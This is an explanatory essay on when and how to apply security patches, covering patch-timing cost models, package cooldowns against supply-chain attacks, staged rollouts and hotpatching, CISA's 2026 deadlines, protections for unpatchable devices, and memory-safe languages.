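Administrators often have good reasons to wait before installing a patch. It may conflict with other software, so a hospital might test it with its patient-records system first. Many patches require a restart, which a factory may allow only during planned maintenance. Poor records also cause some delays, because staff won't know to patch a server that a former colleague set up without recording it.

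A faulty update can also do as much harm as an attack. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals and airlines. The update changed detection rules and wasn't a security patch, but it gave administrators a reason to be wary of installing anything on every machine at once.

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, treated waiting as a rational choice and tried to work out how long it should last. They compared two costs on day *t* after a patch's release:

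- The cost of patching is the chance that the patch is faulty multiplied by the cost of recovering from a faulty patch, plus the cost of installing it.
- The cost of not patching is the chance of a break-in multiplied by the cost of recovering from one.

The risk that a patch is faulty falls over time, because a patch that many people have installed without trouble is probably sound. The risk of an attack on an unpatched system rises as attack tools spread. Beattie and colleagues advised administrators to patch as soon as the first risk is no greater than the second.

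Beattie and colleagues examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001 to estimate how often patches are faulty. Of the 112 that had a patch, vendors later revised or withdrew 20 (about 18%). Three of the revised patches were faulty too. Half of the problems became public within 17.5 days, but one took 500. Problems came to light noticeably more slowly after about ten days, and more slowly again after 30, so the researchers suggested patching at one of those two points.

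This advice rested almost entirely on data about faulty patches, because they had no good data on the chance of a break-in. The 18% also overstates the danger. One Microsoft patch was counted as faulty for six months even though it caused no trouble in the first four. They added in a footnote that the advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, since nobody would be left to discover the faults.

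The day on which the two costs are equal isn't necessarily the cheapest day to patch. It is better to ask whether one more day of waiting adds more risk than it removes. Suppose a break-in would cost *B* and attackers have a chance *h* of succeeding each day. A faulty patch would cost *F*, the patch is faulty with probability *q*, and other users discover faults at a daily rate *r*. The expected cost of waiting *t* days is then

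*B*(1 − e^(−*ht*)) + *Fq*e^(−*rt*).

The cost is lowest when the daily increase in the first term equals the daily decrease in the second, so that *Bh*e^(−*ht*) = *Fqr*e^(−*rt*). If faults come to light faster than attacks arrive (*r* > *h*), this gives a best delay of

*t* = ln(*Fqr*/(*Bh*)) / (*r* − *h*),

or zero if *Fqr* is at most *Bh*.

Suppose a break-in costs 100, a faulty patch costs 20, the chance that the patch is faulty is 5%, and *r* = 0.2. If *h* is 0.0005, which adds up to about a 17% chance of a break-in over a year, the best delay is seven days. If *h* is ten times higher, patching at once is best.

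| Delay | Expected cost at *h* = 0.0005 | Expected cost at *h* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 days | 0.60 | 3.69 |
| 30 days | 1.49 | 13.93 |
| 43 days | 2.13 | 19.35 |

The change happens at *h* = 0.002, or one chance in 500 per day. At the lower risk, the 2002 rule gives a wait of six days, which is nearly right. The rule's wait at the higher risk is a day and a half, which costs about 50% more than patching immediately.

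The actual daily risk is close to zero until somebody has a working exploit, and it can jump when a campaign begins. An administrator who waited a week to install a patch used to face little risk for most of that week, because no exploit had appeared yet. If attackers can write an exploit on the first day, the risk may rise before other users have found the patch's faults.

A later model by Ioannidis, Pym and Williams treats each new patch as a shock to both the secrecy of an organisation's data and the availability of its systems. They caution that the model would need more detail for practical use, such as how critical each component is to the business. The missing data are probably a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. Vendors know how often they withdraw patches and how many customers each fault affected, and they could publish these figures for every product. Decoy systems could provide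 estimates of the daily risk of attack, with separate figures for machines that face the internet and machines that don't.

### Waiting periods for new software versions

In a supply-chain attack, an attacker adds malicious code to a package that other programs use, and the developers of those programs install it as an ordinary update. In September 2025 an attacker stole the login details of one maintainer on npm, the main source of JavaScript packages, and published malicious versions of about 14 packages. People download these packages more than two billion times a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the community caught the malicious versions after roughly two hours, but automatic tools can pick up a new version within minutes.

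Developers can avoid many supply-chain attacks by waiting a few days before they adopt a new version, a practice called a cooldown. Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates, now waits at least three days by default. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which gave attackers a window of less than a week. After a later attack on a package for the programming language Rust, Willison (2026) guessed that cooldowns were "our best defense right now".

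Few projects had chosen to delay updates before the three-day default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 had turned on a cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026. About two thirds of those that set a general delay chose seven days. Fewer than a tenth set different delays for major and minor updates, so most developers will probably keep whatever default a tool gives them.

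A cooldown conflicts with the advice to patch quickly. *YUL* (2026) objects that projects already run outdated packages until someone accepts an update, and that cooldowns add days to the delay. The usual solution is to exempt security fixes. InfoQ (2026) notes that Dependabot does so, but *Package managers need to cool down* reports that other tools handle them differently. The exemption makes sense because a routine update does little to reduce the risk of a break-in, while a security fix may reduce it a great deal.

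The exemption helps only if the tool recognises a release as a security fix. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing them, and rclone's maintainers have released fixes before the CVE numbers arrived. Their users may have to wait as long as they would for a routine release, while attackers can already see the fix. Attackers could also present a malicious release as an urgent security fix. A tool should therefore grant the exemption only when someone other than the package's publisher has confirmed the flaw.

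Brockmeier (2026) describes another complaint, that people who wait are free-riding on those who install first. Beattie and colleagues noticed the same problem in their own advice. Free-riding matters less for malicious code, because researchers and automated scanners can examine a release without using it in a real product. But accidental faults often appear only on real systems, so somebody has to install first. GitHub also concedes that a cooldown does little against a backdoor that stays dormant for months.

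Researchers could test cooldowns of one, three and seven days on past releases, counting how many malicious versions each would have blocked and how many security fixes it would have delayed because they weren't labelled as such.

### Staged rollouts, rollback and patching without a restart

An organisation doesn't need to wait days to learn whether an update is safe if enough machines install it quickly. In a staged rollout, a vendor or IT department installs an update on a small group of machines, watches for problems and then adds more. If a fault crashes one machine in 1,000, a first group of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one crash. A vendor with millions of customers could reach that many machines within an hour. The first group is less likely to reveal faults that take weeks to appear or affect only unusual set-ups, so a hospital with rare equipment still has to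 run its own tests.

Xiao and colleagues argue that rollouts staged over several weeks no longer work, because attackers can study the patch as soon as the first group receives it. Everyone in the last group remains vulnerable until the rollout ends. Organisations could shorten the stages and patch internet-facing machines early, although administrators may be especially reluctant to test new patches on those machines.

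Rollback restores the previous version when an update fails, so a faulty patch does less harm. In the illustration, if rollback cut that harm from 20 to 5, patching immediately would be best even at the lower risk of attack. Rollback has to work even when a machine won't start properly, which was the problem with many of the computers that crashed in 2024. It also brings back the flaw, and attackers can now study the fix, so the machine needs other protection until a corrected patch arrives.

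Some patches don't need a restart. The system loads a corrected piece of code into memory and redirects the running program to it. Microsoft releases some Windows patches this way and calls them hotpatches. On Autopatch's schedule, a hotpatch could take effect up to four days sooner for some users, who would otherwise run the old code until the forced restart. This method works best for small changes. If a patch changes how a program stores its data, the data already in memory may not fit the new code.

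Vendors could measure how many of their past security fixes would have worked as hotpatches. To learn how short a staged rollout can safely be, they could also introduce known faults into test updates and measure how many machines and hours it takes to detect each kind.

### Deadlines for US agencies

CISA's June 2026 directive shortens the deadlines for the most dangerous flaws. CISA (2026) gave as one reason that AI may leave defenders less time between a patch and its exploitation. The previous directive gave agencies 14 days to fix listed flaws with CVE numbers assigned after 2021, and six months for older ones. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes the new deadlines:

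| Deadline | Main cases |
|---|---|
| 3 days, with a check for break-ins | The flaw is on CISA's list and gives an attacker total control |
| 3 days | Some flaws that are not on the list, such as one on an exposed machine that attackers can automate and that gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws on the list, and some dangerous ones that are not |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations |
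| Next system upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

At one large agency, CISA found that about 1% of vulnerabilities on individual machines had a three-day deadline and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The three-day deadline therefore looks achievable, though other agencies may have more exposed systems. From 7 December, FedRAMP will require cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. This is a cautious response to AI agents, but it gives providers more urgent work.

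A deadline that starts when CISA lists a flaw can still come too late. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, described a deadline of 29 October, three days after the listing but eight days after the fixes came out. There had been many attack attempts in the meantime. The new three-day limit for some unlisted flaws could help in such cases once agencies must meet it, starting 7 December.

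Patching also doesn't remove an attacker who has already got in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises CISA's guidance for the most urgent cases. Staff should identify the affected systems within two hours of the listing and collect evidence before they patch, because switching a computer off erases its memory. They should finish a report on any break-in within 72 hours. This work is demanding even for an agency with its own security team, and a small council or school would probably need outside help.

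Researchers could compare agencies' patching times and break-ins before and after December with those of similar organisations that don't have to follow the directive. They should also check whether the flaws that agencies put off fixing lead to more attacks than CISA expected.

### Systems that stay unpatched

An agency can also get a longer deadline by taking a vulnerable system off the internet. For some equipment this is more realistic than patching. Xiao and colleagues note that industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances often have fixed maintenance windows, guarantees of continuous service, or firmware that only the vendor can change. Beattie and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that US rules required certain medical systems to keep the configuration regulators had certified. A device whose maker no longer supports it may never get a patch, so attackers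 can keep using the same exploit until the owner replaces the device.

Taking a device off the internet prevents attackers from reaching it directly and requires no change to the device. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that the number of internet-exposed Danfoss controllers in France had fallen by 71% after a cyberattack. Many owners were evidently able to disconnect such equipment or hide it from the internet, but did so only after the attack. Engineers who need remote access can connect through a protected gateway, but owners then need to patch the gateway very quickly, because attackers also target remote-access software, as they did with BeyondTrust's in February.

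Segmentation limits what an attacker can reach after breaking in. A hospital could put an old scanner on its own part of the network and allow it to contact only the server that stores its images. An infected office computer then can't reach the scanner, and an attacker who controls the scanner can't easily reach the office computers. The hospital has to find out which connections the scanner needs, since blocking the wrong one could delay a patient's treatment.

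The PaperCut attacks show that a vulnerable machine's privileges also matter. GreyNoise found that in some of the 12 organisations where the attacker gained control of the whole network, the print server ran on the machine that managed the network or used an account with full control over the network. A print server doesn't need control over every other computer, and removing those rights would have made the new flaws less damaging. In others of the 12, the attacker used two flaws from 2021 that the victim had never patched.

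An organisation can also filter out known attacks with a web application firewall, which examines requests before they reach a website and blocks those that resemble an attack. A firewall run by the internet company Cloudflare stopped the PaperCut attacker at one target. This is weak evidence that these firewalls work, because GreyNoise doesn't say how many of the 395 identified victims also had one. Filters only block attacks they recognise, and an AI agent can quickly try different versions of a request. Strict rules may also block legitimate requests. Filtering is therefore most useful in the hours or days before a patch is installed, and less reliable as the only protection for a device that will never get one.

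Detection has to be fast to help. In one American high school, the PaperCut attacker took control of the whole network within seven minutes of breaking in. Staff who read the alerts the next morning could only have cleaned up the damage. Security software can disconnect a suspicious machine automatically, but a hospital would need to decide in advance which devices the software may disconnect. An infusion pump, for example, should keep delivering a drug after it loses its network connection.

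The AI Security Institute's simulated networks would be a good place to compare these protections. Researchers could run the same model against copies of a network with and without segmentation, filtering and automatic isolation, then measure how far it gets and how long it takes. The tests should include industrial and medical equipment, where a defence that interrupts normal operation also counts as a failure.

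### Removing whole classes of flaw

Developers can rule out some kinds of flaw when they write software. In languages such as C and C++, a program can write past the end of the space set aside for a message or use memory after giving it up. Attackers can sometimes use these mistakes to take control of the program, and memory-safe languages prevent them. Java checks memory access as the program runs, while Rust does much of the checking beforehand and won't build a program that breaks its rules. Developers can turn off some of Rust's checks in marked sections, which then need careful review.

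Android provides some of the best evidence for writing new code in memory-safe languages. Google reported in 2024 that memory flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after its developers began using these languages for more of their new code. They left most of the old code in place. An organisation can benefit without rewriting everything because new code tends to contain more undiscovered flaws than code that people have been testing for years.

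Switching to a memory-safe language does less to prevent flaws other than memory errors. PaperCut is written in Java, and the cohttp library that Madhavapeddy repaired is written in OCaml. Both languages are memory-safe, but PaperCut and cohttp still had serious vulnerabilities, because memory safety doesn't correct mistakes in an application's logic. It doesn't stop malicious code either, and the supply-chain attack that Willison described affected packages written in Rust, another memory-safe language.

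Migrating to a new language is expensive because developers have to learn it and connect new components to old ones. Rewriting established code can also introduce new mistakes. AI models could lower the cost by translating C into Rust, but their translations, like their patches, may pass the usual tests and still break something users need. Researchers should test translated programs on the unusual inputs that real users depend on, and measure how much of the translated code is in Rust's unsafe sections. They should also record how many hours engineers spend on review, since AI translation saves little if experts have to recheck every line.

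Mitigations take less work than rewriting C or C++ code in another language. They leave the flaw in place but make it harder to exploit. Control Flow Guard, a Windows feature, checks certain jumps in a program to stop an attacker from redirecting them to an unexpected place. A hardware shadow stack keeps a protected copy of each function's return address, and the processor stops the program if the address the function is about to use doesn't match the copy. Xiao and colleagues expect such measures to stop whole classes of exploit, but not every way of attacking a program.

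Mitigations may not stay effective for as long as memory safety does. In May 2026, Mythos Preview was the only model that could reliably get past the V8 sandbox in ExploitBench, but by September GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the benchmark. Developers should test each mitigation against new models as they appear. Running the same exploits with one protection switched off at a time would be especially useful, because it would show which protections still add days of work for an attacker and which add only a few dollars to the cost of an attack.
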